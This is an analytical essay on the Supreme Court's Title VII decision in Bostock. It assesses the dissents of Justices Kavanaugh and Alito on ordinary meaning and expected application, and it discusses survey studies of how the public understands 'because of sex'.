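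Kavanaugh cited *Nix* as a rejection of literalism, but the reading the Court rejected in that case was a technical one from botany. Witnesses had testified that neither "fruit" nor "vegetables" had a special meaning in trade. As Mises Wire points out, the Court turned to an article's common name only when its commercial name did not settle the classification. If the fruit trade had used the words in its own way, that technical meaning would have prevailed over the ordinary one.

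On the meaning of whole phrases, Kavanaugh relied on Chief Justice Roberts's 2011 opinion in *Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T Inc*. The Freedom of Information Act exempts law enforcement records from disclosure if their release could reasonably be expected to cause an "unwarranted invasion of personal privacy". AT&T claimed this exemption, arguing that a corporation is legally a person and that "personal" is the adjective form of "person". Roberts answered, as Courthouse News reported, that people contrast the personal with the corporate, as when they distinguish personal expenses from business expenses. He added that two words together can have a more particular meaning than they do apart. For example, a golden cup is made of gold or looks like it, but a golden boy is charming, lucky and talented.

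Kavanaugh called this reasoning "exactly on point". It helps him in one respect, because the legal sense of "person" did not carry over into a phrase built on it, and he thought Gorsuch had made a similar mistake in assuming that the meaning of Title VII's words did. But AT&T was already losing on the word "personal" alone. Hogan Lovells' *Not all persons are entitled to personal privacy under FOIA*, a law firm's summary, lists the dictionary argument and the company's lack of supporting precedent alongside the argument from the phrase.

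Kavanaugh did not mention *Smith v. United States* (1993), a Supreme Court case in which a literal reading arguably won. John Angus Smith offered an undercover officer his MAC-10, a small automatic weapon, for two ounces of cocaine. Federal law added a prison sentence for anyone who "uses" a firearm during and in relation to a drug trafficking crime, and the sentence was thirty years if the gun was a machine gun or had a silencer. Smith argued that he had used the gun for barter, not as a weapon.

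Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for six justices, held that he had used the gun. She argued that both the dictionary and the "everyday meaning" of "use" supported this reading. She reasoned that people think first of firing a gun when they hear that someone used one, but that the most familiar use does not exclude the others. Congress could have added "as a weapon" but had not. A nearby provision also referred to guns "intended to be used" in offences that consist of trading them.

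Scalia dissented in *Smith*. He accused the majority of confusing how people can use a word with how they ordinarily use it. Someone who asks whether you use a cane wants to know whether you walk with one, not whether you display your grandfather's cane in the hall. Scalia discussed the case again in *A Matter of Interpretation* (1997), where he wrote that "the good textualist is not a literalist", a line Kavanaugh quoted in *Bostock*. Yet Justice Thomas, who joined Alito's dissent in *Bostock*, voted with O'Connor in *Smith*. In *Watson v. United States* (2007) the Court held that someone who receives a gun in exchange for drugs does not "use" it, so under the two decisions only the person who trades away the gun uses it.

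### The dissent step by step

Kavanaugh's argument has four steps:

1. When the literal and the ordinary meaning of a statute differ, courts follow the ordinary meaning.
2. This applies to whole phrases as well as to single words.
3. In common speech, a firing for being gay is not a firing because of sex.
4. Lawmakers and judges have long treated the two as separate, which confirms that this is how people use the words.

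Like Gorsuch, Kavanaugh wanted citizens to be able to rely on the law as they read it. He added that they can hold their representatives to account for a law only if it means what it appears to mean. He thought a court undermines both reliance and accountability when it adopts a "hidden or obscure" reading. He therefore objected to Gorsuch's opinion, which he said split a phrase into words, looked up each one and mechanically put the results together.

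That description is partly unfair. Gorsuch used the word "individual" to choose between two dictionary senses of "discriminate", so he did consider context, but only within the sentence.

As evidence of common speech, Kavanaugh began with Gorsuch's concession that Bostock would have told a friend he had been fired for being gay. He then cited three recent decisions, all written by Gorsuch, in which the Court had relied on what most people would have understood or on how friends talk. In one, *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), Gorsuch had argued that company stock is not "money" by asking when anyone last heard a friend price a car in shares of Microsoft.

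Kavanaugh also imagined an employer who has to dismiss two of four employees, who are a straight man, a straight woman, a gay man and a lesbian. An employer prejudiced against women dismisses the two women, while one prejudiced against gay people dismisses the gay man and the lesbian. Kavanaugh concluded that these are separate biases causing separate harms, and that treating one as a form of the other misunderstands language and psychology. He thought it also misread history, writing that "Seneca Falls was not Stonewall" to contrast the women's rights convention of 1848 with the gay uprising of 1969.

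The example shows that the prejudices differ, but not that Title VII covers only one of them. Suppose the four employees are instead a feminine woman, an unfeminine woman, a masculine man and an unmasculine man. An employer who insists on traditional manners fires the unfeminine woman and the unmasculine man, as Gorsuch's employer did with Hannah and Bob. He also fires different people than an employer who dislikes women would, yet courts treat his decision as sex discrimination. Kavanaugh would have to explain why a difference in outcome excludes prejudice against gay people from the phrase but does not exclude this employer's insistence on traditional manners.

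### Later laws as evidence of usage

Much of the dissent is evidence from legal texts. Kavanaugh wrote that every federal statute that forbids discrimination by sexual orientation names it separately, in addition to sex. Bills introduced in Congress since 1974 have done the same. President Lyndon Johnson's 1967 order forbade sex discrimination in federal employment, as did Richard Nixon's in 1969. When Bill Clinton wanted to protect gay federal employees in 1998, he added sexual orientation to the list of forbidden grounds and did not claim that the ban on sex discrimination already covered them.

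Kavanaugh found that almost every state that forbids both sex discrimination and sexual orientation discrimination also lists them separately. His footnotes record exceptions. Wisconsin defines discrimination because of sex to include discrimination because of sexual orientation, and a 2019 Michigan directive on public employment does something similar. These exceptions may show that some lawmakers see sexual orientation discrimination as a form of sex discrimination, or that they thought readers would not understand the law that way unless it said so.

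Jonathan Skrmetti, in *The triumph of textualism* (2020), cited the same statutes and bills as context that the majority had been able to avoid by focusing narrowly. He was then a senior lawyer for Tennessee, which had filed a brief supporting the employers on behalf of fifteen states.

This kind of evidence has respectable precedent, since Holmes cited a tariff act passed eleven years after the law he was interpreting. But that act defined "vehicle", the disputed word. The laws Kavanaugh cited only place another term beside "sex" or, more often, "gender", the word used in six of the seven provisions he listed from the United States Code. Items in a list can overlap. Title VII lists "race" and "color" together, and nobody infers that discrimination by skin colour cannot also be racial.

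Lawmakers also had a legal reason to name sexual orientation separately. By the time of Clinton's order, six of the ten appeals courts that Kavanaugh counted had already held that Title VII did not cover it, so anyone who wanted to protect gay employees had to add the words, whatever they thought the existing text meant. The 1974 bill is better evidence for Kavanaugh because it came before all ten rulings.

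Kavanaugh's evidence from judges has a similar weakness, because judges' refusal to adopt a legal theory is weak evidence of how the public speaks. He stressed that all 30 judges on the first ten appeals courts to face the question had ruled against coverage. He added that 19 justices had taken part in the Court's five main gay rights cases and none had suggested that discrimination against gay people is sex discrimination, though this would have made those cases much easier. National Review's *Justice Kavanaugh’s Dissent in Title VII Ruling* (2020) used the point against Roberts, who had dissented from the decision on same-sex marriage, *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), without addressing the claim. Roberts had raised the idea at oral argument, where he asked why a man's inability to marry another man was not simply a matter of sex discrimination, but it does not appear in the opinions.

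### What the majority answered

Gorsuch accepted the first two steps. He wrote that courts must be "attuned to the possibility" that a phrase ordinarily bears a different meaning from its terms "when viewed individually or literally". He cited *McBoyle* and *New Prime v. Oliveira* (2019), where the Court had found that an old statute's phrase "contracts of employment" ordinarily included contracts with independent contractors, whom a modern reader might leave out. But he objected that nobody had shown such a difference for Title VII. The employers agreed with him about the meaning of every term, and the dissents offered no other meaning for the terms, separately or together.

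Kavanaugh said that "discriminate because of sex" does not cover sexual orientation, but he never said what the phrase means. In the earlier cases the Court could state the ordinary meaning in a few words. A vehicle is a thing that moves on land, and personal privacy is the kind that involves human concerns. Kavanaugh came closest with "animosity based on sex", which he used for the employer who fires the two women. That cannot be the meaning, because the pension fund in *Manhart* bore women no animosity and still broke the law.

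The lack of a definition does not by itself defeat Kavanaugh's argument. People know that a baby stroller, Kavanaugh's own example, is not a "vehicle" under a ban on vehicles in a park, even if they cannot define the word. But a court needs some account of "discriminate because of sex" to decide the next case, and *Phillips* and *Manhart* limit the accounts available to it.

Gorsuch answered the point about common speech by arguing that speakers name the cause that seems most informative to the listener and leave out the rest, because listing every but-for cause of a dismissal would be tiresome. Title VII requires only that sex be one of those causes. The woman in *Phillips* would probably have told her friends that the company rejected her because she had small children, not because she was a woman, but the company had still discriminated against her because of her sex.

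This explains why Bostock would not volunteer that he had lost his job because he is a man, but it explains less well why he might deny it if a friend suggested it. Kavanaugh claimed that the two men were fired "because they were gay, not because they were men", and a speaker who adds the second half is denying that description, not merely omitting it. *Phillips* is also a less exact parallel than Gorsuch assumed. A friend of Phillips who heard that the company hired fathers of small children would readily agree that it had rejected her for being a woman. Perhaps fewer people would agree that Bostock had been fired for being a man if they heard that the county kept women who dated men.

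Gorsuch's answer also shows that his opinion did not rest on ordinary meaning alone. He acknowledged that people use "because" more selectively in conversation, and he appealed to "the language of law" to move from the ordinary sense of "because of" to but-for causation. The rule that decided the case is therefore a technical legal meaning taken from precedent. A textualist can defend this, since lawyers and employers read Title VII in light of the Court's decisions, and Kavanaugh never denied that the but-for test applies. But because the meaning is technical, "literal" is not quite the right name for the reading Kavanaugh attacked.

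Gorsuch rejected the argument that Title VII does not cover sexual orientation discrimination because it does not contain the words "sexual orientation". He wrote that there is no "canon of donut holes" under which silence about a specific case creates an exception to a general rule. He agreed that homosexuality and sex are distinct concepts, but pointed out that sexual harassment and discrimination against mothers are also conceptually distinct from sex discrimination, and Title VII covers both.

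Gorsuch dismissed the later laws and failed bills because nobody can know why a later Congress passed one bill and not another. Some members may have thought that Title VII already protected gay employees, others may have hoped nobody would notice that it did, and others may never have considered the question. This is a good answer to an argument about what Congress intended, but Kavanaugh had said expressly that the bills mattered only as examples of English usage, and Gorsuch did not address that use of them.

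*Three Lessons About Textualism from the Title VII Case* (2020), by Anita Krishnakumar, answers that treating the bills as evidence of usage still depends on a guess about motives, namely that their sponsors wanted to add sexual orientation because they thought the word "sex" did not cover it. Krishnakumar, a law professor who had joined a brief supporting the majority's reading, also saw an unsettled question of method, since Gorsuch read Title VII by itself while Kavanaugh read it against a "whole code" of statutes and orders that different people had written at different times.

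Kavanaugh in turn accused the majority of confusing ordinary meaning with what legislators subjectively intended. He accepted that Title VII covers sexual harassment and discrimination against men, whatever its drafters had in mind, because people recognise both as discrimination because of sex. He also did not rely on a change in the language, since he thought "because of sex" meant the same in 1964 as in 2020. Gorsuch replied that the dissenters were only pointing out how few people in 1964 expected the Court's result, but this does not answer Kavanaugh's main argument.

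### A set phrase or a sum of its parts

The dissent depends mainly on its claim about common speech. Both sides accept the rule about ordinary meaning, and the later laws matter only as evidence of how people talk. If "discriminate because of sex" is a phrase like "cold war", whose meaning speakers have to learn separately from the meanings of its words, Gorsuch was wrong to interpret it word by word.

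Title VII's wording on sex discrimination does not behave like a set phrase such as "cold war". A set phrase loses its special meaning when a speaker changes or separates its words, so someone who mentions "a cold, long and costly war" is not talking about the United States and the Soviet Union. In Title VII, "race, color, religion" stand between "because of such individual's" and "sex", and each item on the list keeps its meaning. Kavanaugh acknowledged in a footnote that "discriminate because of sex" was his shorthand for words that are not adjacent in the statute. A newcomer to English who knew the individual words could work out what the provision forbids, but not what "cold war" means.

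The expression "sex discrimination" is a better candidate. It is a familiar label, closer to "washing machine", and people do use it to distinguish one category of discrimination from others. Most of Kavanaugh's evidence concerns this label, but the provision Bostock sued under does not contain it. Gorsuch had noted that Congress could have written a ban on "sex discrimination", which might have suggested comparing men and women as groups, but chose other words.

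The comparison with *Smith* is more favourable to Kavanaugh than any of his own examples. "Uses a firearm" is not an idiom either, since a speaker can replace "firearm" with "knife" or "ladder" and someone new to the language could understand each version. Scalia argued that listeners nevertheless assume the object is used for its normal purpose, and so read the phrase more narrowly than its words allow. Listeners may similarly take "because of" to mean the reason that moved the employer, not every fact on which the outcome depended. If so, the majority reads the separate words correctly but the sentence too broadly.

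This version of the argument brings back the dispute that Kavanaugh tried to avoid by granting the literal point. If "because of" refers to the employer's reason, a court has to say what the reason was, and the ordinary meaning of the phrase does not settle whether Berman and Krishnamurthi or Koppelman described that reason correctly. Ordinary meaning could still support the dissent if competent speakers, told all the facts, would deny that Bostock lost his job because of his sex. Kavanaugh supported this factual claim about speakers with legal texts and his own sense of the language, not with the kind of survey that researchers have since carried out.

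## Meaning and expected application in Justice Alito's dissent

Alito argued that the majority's reading of Title VII fails on the text alone, whereas Kavanaugh granted, for the sake of argument, that the words taken literally might cover the firing of a gay employee. Alito added that even if the words left room for the majority's reading, nobody in 1964 would have understood them that way. Much of his argument depends on what Americans knew and believed in 1964, a date that mattered little to Kavanaugh.

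### Two different concepts

Alito accepted much of Gorsuch's account of Title VII. He agreed that sex need not be the sole or main cause of a firing and that the law protects individuals rather than groups. "All that is true, but so what?" he wrote. He even applied the "motivating factor" test of the 1991 amendment, which is easier for plaintiffs to meet. He objected that an employer who acts solely on sexual orientation or gender identity has not acted on sex at all, so how large a part sex must play makes no difference.

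Alito started from the definition Gorsuch had assumed, that "sex" means being biologically male or female. He argued that because both men and women can be gay or transgender, neither trait is specific to one sex. He also cited a historical counterpart to the employers' application form. The armed forces refused to enlist gay people in 1964, and for years afterwards they required applicants to complete a form asking whether they were homosexual.

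Alito also used Gorsuch's office party example against him. He wrote that the manager already knew the model employee was a woman and had not objected to that, and that he fired her because of the sexual orientation he learned of at the party. But an employer may act on more than the last fact he learns. The company in *Phillips* could have known that an applicant was a woman before it learned that she had small children, and it would still have rejected her because of her sex.

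Gorsuch had written that homosexuality and transgender status are "inextricably bound up with sex". Alito answered that Title VII forbids discrimination because of sex itself, not because of everything people define by reference to sex. He asked whether, on the majority's reasoning, an employer would break the law by refusing to hire someone with a record of sexual harassment. The example is weak because an employer who turns away harassers of both sexes treats a man and a woman with the same record alike, and so passes Gorsuch's test. Alito conceded that the majority did not claim to cover everything related to sex, but he thought it had drawn an arbitrary line between things closely related to sex and things distantly related to it.

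Alito also rejected the argument, accepted by six judges in *Zarda*, that discrimination based on sexual orientation relies on sex stereotypes. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), an accounting firm passed over a woman for partnership after some of her colleagues criticised her as too forceful and not feminine enough. Alito read the case to mean that a stereotype can be evidence that an employer relied on sex, but that Title VII does not forbid stereotyping itself. In his view, the belief that people should be attracted only to the opposite sex is a stereotype about both men and women, so it is not evidence that the employer relied on sex.

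The most effective part of Alito's textual argument concerns what the majority had to prove. In the comparator dispute, Alito thought his description of the employer's objection was right, but he pointed out that the majority's argument would fail even if its description were equally plausible. Gorsuch had refused to consider the history because he thought the text was unambiguous. If the text allows both descriptions, that reason no longer holds, and a court has to look at what else readers in 1964 knew. Desai, who criticizes all the opinions' claims for the text, goes further, arguing in *Text Is Not Enough* that the semantic meaning of Title VII's words gives little guidance on how to resolve the case.

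### A reader in 1964

Alito reproduced the full definitions of "sex" from the unabridged dictionaries of the 1960s. All of them gave the division into male and female as the primary meaning. A few also listed other senses, including "to neck passionately" and the sexual instinct as it shows itself in behaviour, and he thought it absurd that Title VII would protect either. These definitions did not weaken Gorsuch's argument, which already assumed the biological meaning. But Alito added that dictionaries are only one kind of evidence about what people understood. He wrote that textualists do not read statutes as if a radio telescope had picked them up from an unknown civilisation, and he quoted Judge Easterbrook's warning against slicing a statute into phrases while ignoring its setting. Easterbrook had voted with the majority in *Hively*, so he evidently did not think the warning ruled out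 the employees' reading.

To apply his approach, Alito imagined a group of average Americans reading the bill in 1964 to write to their representatives about it. He asked whether they would have thought it forbade discrimination against gay or transgender employees. Krishnakumar contrasts this kind of support with Gorsuch's, which came largely from a long line of Title VII decisions.

Part of Alito's evidence is the history of the phrase. California's 1879 constitution prohibited barring anyone from a lawful business or profession "on account of sex", the Nineteenth Amendment of 1920 used the same words for the right to vote, and President Kennedy ordered the civil service in 1961 to choose staff "without regard to sex". Alito concluded that a century of campaigning by women had made the idea familiar by 1964, and that it meant equal treatment for men and women.

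The rest of Alito's evidence concerns how the country treated gay people. The American Psychiatric Association classed same-sex attraction as a mental disorder until 1973. In 1964, sodomy was a crime in every state except Illinois, and Congress had made it a felony in the District of Columbia, punishable by up to ten years in prison. Federal agencies could refuse to employ gay people until 1975. A Florida legislative committee was finishing a six-year campaign against gay teachers, during which the state apparently revoked at least 71 teaching certificates. Alito asked whether anyone in such a country would have thought Congress had forbidden private employers to do what the federal government did as official policy.

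Alito made a simpler argument about transgender employees, writing that the public could not have understood the law to cover a concept it did not have. The word "transgender" is said to date from the early 1970s, the term "gender identity" apparently first appeared in an academic article in 1964, and psychiatrists did not recognise a related diagnosis until 1980.

Alito's example from immigration law comes closest to showing how lawyers of the time understood "because of sex". The Immigration and Nationality Act of 1952 forbade discrimination "because of sex" and also excluded foreigners with a "psychopathic personality". In *Boutilier v. INS* (1967) the Supreme Court held that the exclusion covered homosexuals, and it upheld a deportation on that ground. Three justices disagreed, but apparently nobody argued that this reading conflicted with the Act's ban on sex discrimination. By Alito's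 account, however, that ban applied to naturalisation, the grant of citizenship, so a lawyer fighting a deportation had little reason to raise it, whatever he thought the phrase meant.

### Social media companies and the word "employer"

Gorsuch replied that Alito was describing what people in 1964 expected the law to do, not what its words meant. The meaning of a statute's words sets the conditions a case must meet for the statute to apply. An expected application is a case that people would have thought the statute covered when it was enacted. People can fully understand the conditions and still fail to foresee a case that meets them.

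Kavanaugh gave an uncontroversial example in a footnote. Title VII applies to employers, and although social media companies did not exist in 1964, a court can hold one liable for refusing to hire women without changing the meaning of "employer." Such a company pays people to work for it, which is what made something an employer in 1964. Kavanaugh thought *Bostock* instead raised the question of what "discriminate because of sex" means.

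The social media example weakens Alito's argument about gender identity. The public of 1964 had no concept of gender identity, but that does not exclude Stephens from the statute, just as the public's ignorance of social media does not exclude social media companies. A funeral home fired Stephens, whom it regarded as a man, because she planned to live and work as a woman, and people in 1964 could have understood that without any modern term. Whether the funeral home fired her because of sex depends on the conditions in the statute.

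The social media example is a weaker objection to his argument about sexual orientation. Readers in 1964 had no opinion about social media companies, but they knew that gay people existed and that employers fired them. Alito claims that these readers would have considered such firings and said that the law did not cover them. If so, their answer might reflect how they understood the words.

### Whose expectations, and when

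Gorsuch agreed that history can be evidence of meaning, for example by showing that a word's meaning has changed since enactment. SCOTUSblog explains that a gap between the Court's reading and how people applied the law in the past can sometimes be a sign of such a change, but the parties in *Bostock* agreed that the meaning of these words had not changed. Gorsuch therefore thought that the employers could argue only from expectations about how the law would apply, which he treated as closely related to legislative intent. A lawyer could easily say that legislators intended only the applications they expected.

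Justice Gorsuch also doubted that the result was as unexpected as the employers claimed. Gay and transgender employees began filing complaints under Title VII within a few years of its passage, including one in 1969 and another in 1974. A 1973 note in the *Yale Law Journal* discussed whether the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional ban on sex discrimination with similar wording, might protect gay people. Alito called this evidence worse than feeble, and it does little to show how the average reader understood Title VII in 1964.

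Gorsuch's questions about how to measure expectations are harder to dismiss. He asked how many people must foresee an application before it counts as expected, whether to look only at the day of enactment or to allow time for people to work out a law's implications, and whether to count people who had no reason to think about the matter. He also asked what to do about people who change their minds after hearing a new argument, and how specifically to describe the application.

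Alito's imagined letter-writers settle some of these questions, since they are ordinary citizens living in 1964 with the text in front of them. They leave open how the employer's action should be described. Alito asked whether they would have thought that the bill banned discrimination because of sexual orientation, and they would surely have said no. Many might have said yes if he had asked whether it banned firing a man for conduct that the employer accepts in a woman. On the majority's account of the facts, both questions describe what happened to Bostock. If a survey got different answers to them, the difference would show the effect of a label, but a judge could not tell from it which answer gives the meaning.

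Gorsuch also feared that courts would apply such objections unevenly. The Americans with Disabilities Act forbids any "public entity" to discriminate against a qualified person with a disability. Gorsuch wrote that nobody objected when courts applied the Act to post offices, but when a prisoner relied on it in *Pennsylvania Department of Corrections v. Yeskey* (1998), Pennsylvania argued that Congress had not envisioned its use in state prisons. The Court held that where the text is unambiguous, it does not matter whether Congress anticipated a specific application. Gorsuch concluded that people will often call it unexpected when a protective law benefits an unpopular group, and that a court which gives weight to their surprise favours the popular.

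*Yeskey* supports refusing to make an exception for prisoners, since a state prison system is a public entity on any ordinary understanding of the words. It does not show that the words of Title VII are equally clear. Alito denied seeking an exception to the text. He argued that the attitudes of 1964 help to explain what the text conveyed, and a judge cannot answer that argument by assuming that the text is unambiguous.

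Finally, Gorsuch argued that a rule against unexpected applications would overturn settled law. In 1965, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission said that employers could list men's and women's jobs separately in advertisements, which it considered helpful rather than discriminatory. It reversed that position by the end of the decade. Courts at first rejected claims by mothers and by women whose supervisors had harassed them. Alito wrote that discrimination of the kind in *Phillips* was plainly because of biological sex, but a federal appeals court had ruled for the company in that case in 1969.

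### Where the two come apart

Alito offered another account of Title VII's meaning, although Gorsuch wrongly said that neither dissent had. In Alito's account, the statute requires equal treatment for men and women and forbids treating people worse because they are biologically male or female. Gorsuch could accept all of this, since he thought an employer who keeps a woman who dates men but fires a man who dates men does not treat the two equally. The meaning Alito drew from the history of the phrase therefore fits either result, and he needs the attitudes of 1964 to exclude gay employees from the statute's protection.

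Those attitudes can legitimately bear on meaning. Readers assume that lawmakers write against a shared background, so they may reject a reading that would make Congress forbid, without explanation, something the whole government practises. Alito had this inference in mind when he quoted the scholar John Manning on reading words as someone familiar with the social conventions of the time would. But public approval of a practice does not by itself show that a general rule does not cover it. Alito wrote that people in 1964 would not have thought discrimination against gay people "evil at all". That may explain why nobody expected the law to forbid it, but it is very weak evidence of how they used the words "because of sex".

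Interracial marriage is the hardest case for Alito's method. He relied on the history of white supremacy to set it apart, and admitted that without history it is "not easy to see" how the decisions protecting employees in such marriages fit the statute's words. But he offered no evidence that average readers of the bill would have understood it to protect a white employee with a black wife. Many states still prohibited such marriages in 1964, and the Court did not strike down those laws until 1967. If official policy is evidence of what readers could not have taken "because of sex" to cover, the same should be true of "because of race". Alito used the history of race to explain why the statute covers more than its words suggest, and the history of sexual orientation to explain why it does not cover discrimination on that ground.

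Scalia's record does not settle whether a textualist may argue from expectations. Alito followed *Reading Law*, but Gorsuch cited the same book for the point that unexpected applications show only that the legislature wanted general coverage. Bryan Garner, who wrote the book with Scalia, tweeted on the day of the decision that Scalia would have joined Alito, because the argument that nobody ever thought a law meant something "carried a lot of weight with him". Garner himself would have joined Gorsuch. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Holds Title VII Prohibits Discrimination Based Upon Sexual Orientation* reprints the tweet. It also says that the majority's reasoning in *Bostock* supports Scalia's dissent in *King v. Burwell*, a dispute over tax credits for health insurance in which one side argued that Congress could never have meant to put the credits at risk.

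A textualist can distinguish meaning from expected application by asking why readers would have denied that a statute covered a case. If they would still have denied it after someone explained the facts and the rule, because they did not use the words that way, their denial is evidence of meaning. If they had never considered the argument, or did not want the people concerned to have protection, it is evidence only of what they expected. Alito's survey of 1964 cannot separate these reasons. The later history gives him some support, since the Supreme Court accepted the claim of mothers in 1971 and appeals courts accepted harassment claims by the late 1970s, while no appeals court accepted sexual orientation claims until 2017. If the words covered all three equally well, judges took far longer to recognize this for sexual orientation. But attitudes towards gay people were also changing over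 those decades, and the hostility that Alito documented might itself have made judges slow to accept the claim.

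## Evidence of how ordinary readers understand "because of sex"

Kavanaugh and Alito both made claims about ordinary people that a researcher could in principle check. Kavanaugh wrote that "few in 1964 (or today)" would describe a firing for sexual orientation as a firing because of sex. Alito wrote that a survey of every living American in 1964 would have found hardly anyone who thought discrimination because of sex meant discrimination because of sexual orientation. Later, at the oral argument in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), Chief Justice Roberts suggested that a poll of 100 ordinary English speakers might be the most useful way to settle what a statute means. Bryan Garner, Scalia's co-author, who was arguing the case, answered that ordinary readers would be "a little bit befuddled by the legal language".

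Surveying ordinary readers fits much of what textualists say about their own method. Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the Court after *Bostock*, has described textualists as the people's agents, who read a law's words as the people would understand them. If so, it matters how people actually understand those words. Some legal scholars have run surveys to find out, and others have searched large collections of text from the period when Title VII was enacted.

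### Test sentences

Berman and Krishnamurthi support the dissents by appealing to their own sense of the language, as lawyers usually do when they check a claim about ordinary meaning. In one of their examples, a lesbian motorcycle club advertises for a mechanic and turns down a straight man. One friend says the club rejected him because of his sex, and another says it was because of his sexual orientation. Berman and Krishnamurthi think these friends are disagreeing, which they would not be if the second explanation were a case of the first. They also quote the law professor Cass Sunstein, who thinks someone could oppose discrimination because of sex but not discrimination because of sexual orientation without making a logical error or misunderstanding English.

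Both examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The friends may be disagreeing about the club's motive, since a club that wants only women and a club that wants only gay staff would both turn Stan down. Friends of the woman in *Phillips* could have had the same disagreement, yet the Court held that her case fell under Title VII. Sunstein's speaker resembles someone who says, "I am opposed to gambling, but I am not opposed to church raffles." That person isn't confused either, but a raffle is still gambling, so the second half of the sentence makes an exception to the first.

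Koppelman objects that, by Berman and Krishnamurthi's logic, a woman imprisoned for doing something that only men may do would not be punished because of her sex, although most speakers would surely say that she was.

Berman and Krishnamurthi admit that context can change whether a firing is naturally described as "because of sex". Suppose an employer who refuses to employ gay people knows an employee, Alex, only by email, and knows that Alex is dating the employer's neighbour, Blake. When the employer meets Alex, he discovers that Alex and Blake are of the same sex, and fires Alex. Asked whether this was because of Alex's sex, the employer would most naturally say no and mention sexual orientation, but Berman and Krishnamurthi think that a yes would not be out of place, because the employer had just learned Alex's sex. They see the case differently if the employer already knew Alex's sex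 and learned only Blake's. The employer has the same objection in both versions, so small details in how a survey describes such a firing can be expected to influence the replies.

### Macleod's experiments

Courts had held that the ordinary meaning of phrases such as "because of" requires but-for causation. In *Ordinary Causation* (2019), James Macleod, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, tested how people use such phrases and concluded that other standards of causation come closer to ordinary intuitions than the but-for standard does. This finding bears on the majority's argument in *Bostock*. If people do not use "because of" to mean "but for", then proving that sex was a but-for cause of a firing does not prove that they would call it a firing because of sex. Finding that out would require asking them about the firing itself.

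In *Finding Original Public Meaning*, Macleod (2021) surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans before the Court ruled in June 2020, when they could not yet have learned the "right" answer from news of the decision. Respondents read a short story about an employer who fires someone, then answered questions including whether the employer had fired the employee "because of" their "sex". Macleod calls this an applied-meaning experiment because people apply the words to a case rather than define them.

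Macleod ran four studies. One concerned an employee fired for their sexual orientation, as Bostock and Zarda were, and another concerned a transgender employee, like Stephens. A third concerned gender stereotypes, as in *Price Waterhouse*, where a woman's colleagues thought her too forceful for partnership. The fourth addressed a possible bias. People are more likely to call something a cause when they disapprove of it, so respondents who thought the employer had behaved badly might say "because of sex" to condemn the employer. Macleod therefore repeated the sexual orientation study with the story's moral slant reversed.

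Macleod concluded that the majority was "probably right". His conference abstract *Because of Sex*, written while the cases were still pending, reported that most respondents said an employer who fires someone because of sexual orientation or transgender status also fires that person because of sex. They said so even when applying a narrow definition of "sex" from the time of enactment, like the one the employers wanted. The results were even stronger when the question used the words of the 1991 amendment and asked whether sex was a "motivating factor".

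The comparison with stereotyping is the most useful part of the design. A bare majority for "because of sex" is hard to interpret without knowing how many people would say the same about a case that every lawyer accepts. Macleod's respondents saw the sexual orientation case as no less clearly covered than the stereotyping case, and the transgender case as more clearly covered. This is a problem for Kavanaugh, who treated sexual orientation as the obvious outlier in common speech, but less of a problem for Alito, who denied that Title VII forbids stereotyping in itself.

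The surveys also bear on the dispute over what Bostock would tell a friend about why he was fired. Gorsuch thought that people merely leave sex out of such an account, while Kavanaugh thought that they would deny it was the reason. A survey can distinguish these explanations by asking people directly whether sex was a reason. On Macleod's evidence, most do not deny it, which supports Gorsuch's explanation. But agreeing with a description that a researcher supplies is easier than coming up with it, and Kavanaugh could reply that a phrase's ordinary meaning is the one that comes to mind without help.

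### How the question shapes the answer

In *Two Types of Empirical Textualism* (2021), Kevin Tobia and John Mikhail ran an experiment that asked members of the public about discrimination "because of" sex. They found some support for the *Bostock* majority, but the results varied with the questions they asked. They warned against "uncritical reliance on simple, one-dimensional survey methods" for complex legal language.

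This could have several causes. One appears in the opinions themselves, where each justice in effect asked the ordinary reader a different question. The table lists four ways of asking about a man fired for being gay.

| Question | What a respondent has to decide | Who reads Title VII this way |
|---|---|---|
| Did the employer fire him because of his sex? | Whether sex explains the firing, as people normally use "because of" | Kavanaugh, who expected the answer no |
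| Was his sex a motivating factor? | Whether sex played any part in the employer's reasons | Courts applying the 1991 amendment |
| Would the employer have fired him if he had been a woman? | Whether the imagined woman is attracted to men or to women | Gorsuch, who expected the answer no |
| Does discrimination because of sex mean discrimination because of sexual orientation? | Whether the two categories are the same | Alito, who expected the answer no |

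The answer to Gorsuch's question depends on whether the respondent imagines a woman who dates men or a lesbian, even though the question looks the most neutral because it asks for a prediction and leaves out the words "because of". If the researcher specifies which woman to imagine, the survey assumes the answer to the question that divided the Court. If the researcher leaves it open, the result shows which comparator comes to mind more readily. A textualist would still need a reason to think that this determines what Congress enacted.

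Alito's question is slanted the other way, since people may say no only because the labels differ. They might say no for the same reason if asked whether discrimination because of sex means discrimination against mothers. Macleod's question falls between these extremes, because respondents hear what happened and then judge whether the statutory phrase fits.

Macleod also gives a reason to prefer questions of this type. Textualists often defend their method by saying that it gives people fair notice of the law. Macleod finds the idea of fair notice strange if the person receiving it has no course of action in mind and no particular law to consult. Someone who relies on a statute asks whether it covers a particular act, such as dismissing an employee who has mentioned his husband, and seldom asks what "because of sex" means in general. This is a good argument against Alito's question, but it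 depends on fair notice being the point of textualism. A textualist who cares mainly about holding Congress to the words it passed could accept a more abstract question.

In Macleod's view, whenever textualists imagine an ordinary reader, they choose, usually without noticing, what type of question the reader answers and what the reader knows apart from the text. Gorsuch's reader knows the Court's earlier decisions, while Alito's knows that psychiatrists classed homosexuality as an illness. Macleod thinks judges have been inconsistent about both choices, which leaves them free to imagine whichever reader gives the result they want.

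Tobia and Mikhail describe the division among the justices in similar terms. On what they call the "ordinary criteria" view, a statute's ordinary meaning is what ordinary people understand by it. On the "legal criteria" view, it combines the common understanding of the words with their existing legal meanings and what follows from these. They place Alito and Kavanaugh in the first group and Gorsuch in the second.

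If Macleod's results are right, they count against the dissenters under the dissenters' own test. They also support Gorsuch's conclusion, though he did not use that test. He could have dismissed the surveys if they had come out the other way, since he had already written that conversational habits do not control the legal analysis.

### Respondents who were not there in 1964

Macleod's respondents answered more than half a century after Congress passed Title VII. He defends using their answers by arguing that the justices, and the appeals judges before them, all agreed that the ordinary meaning of the relevant words had not changed in that time. He also gave respondents the narrow definition of "sex" to guard against a change in the language.

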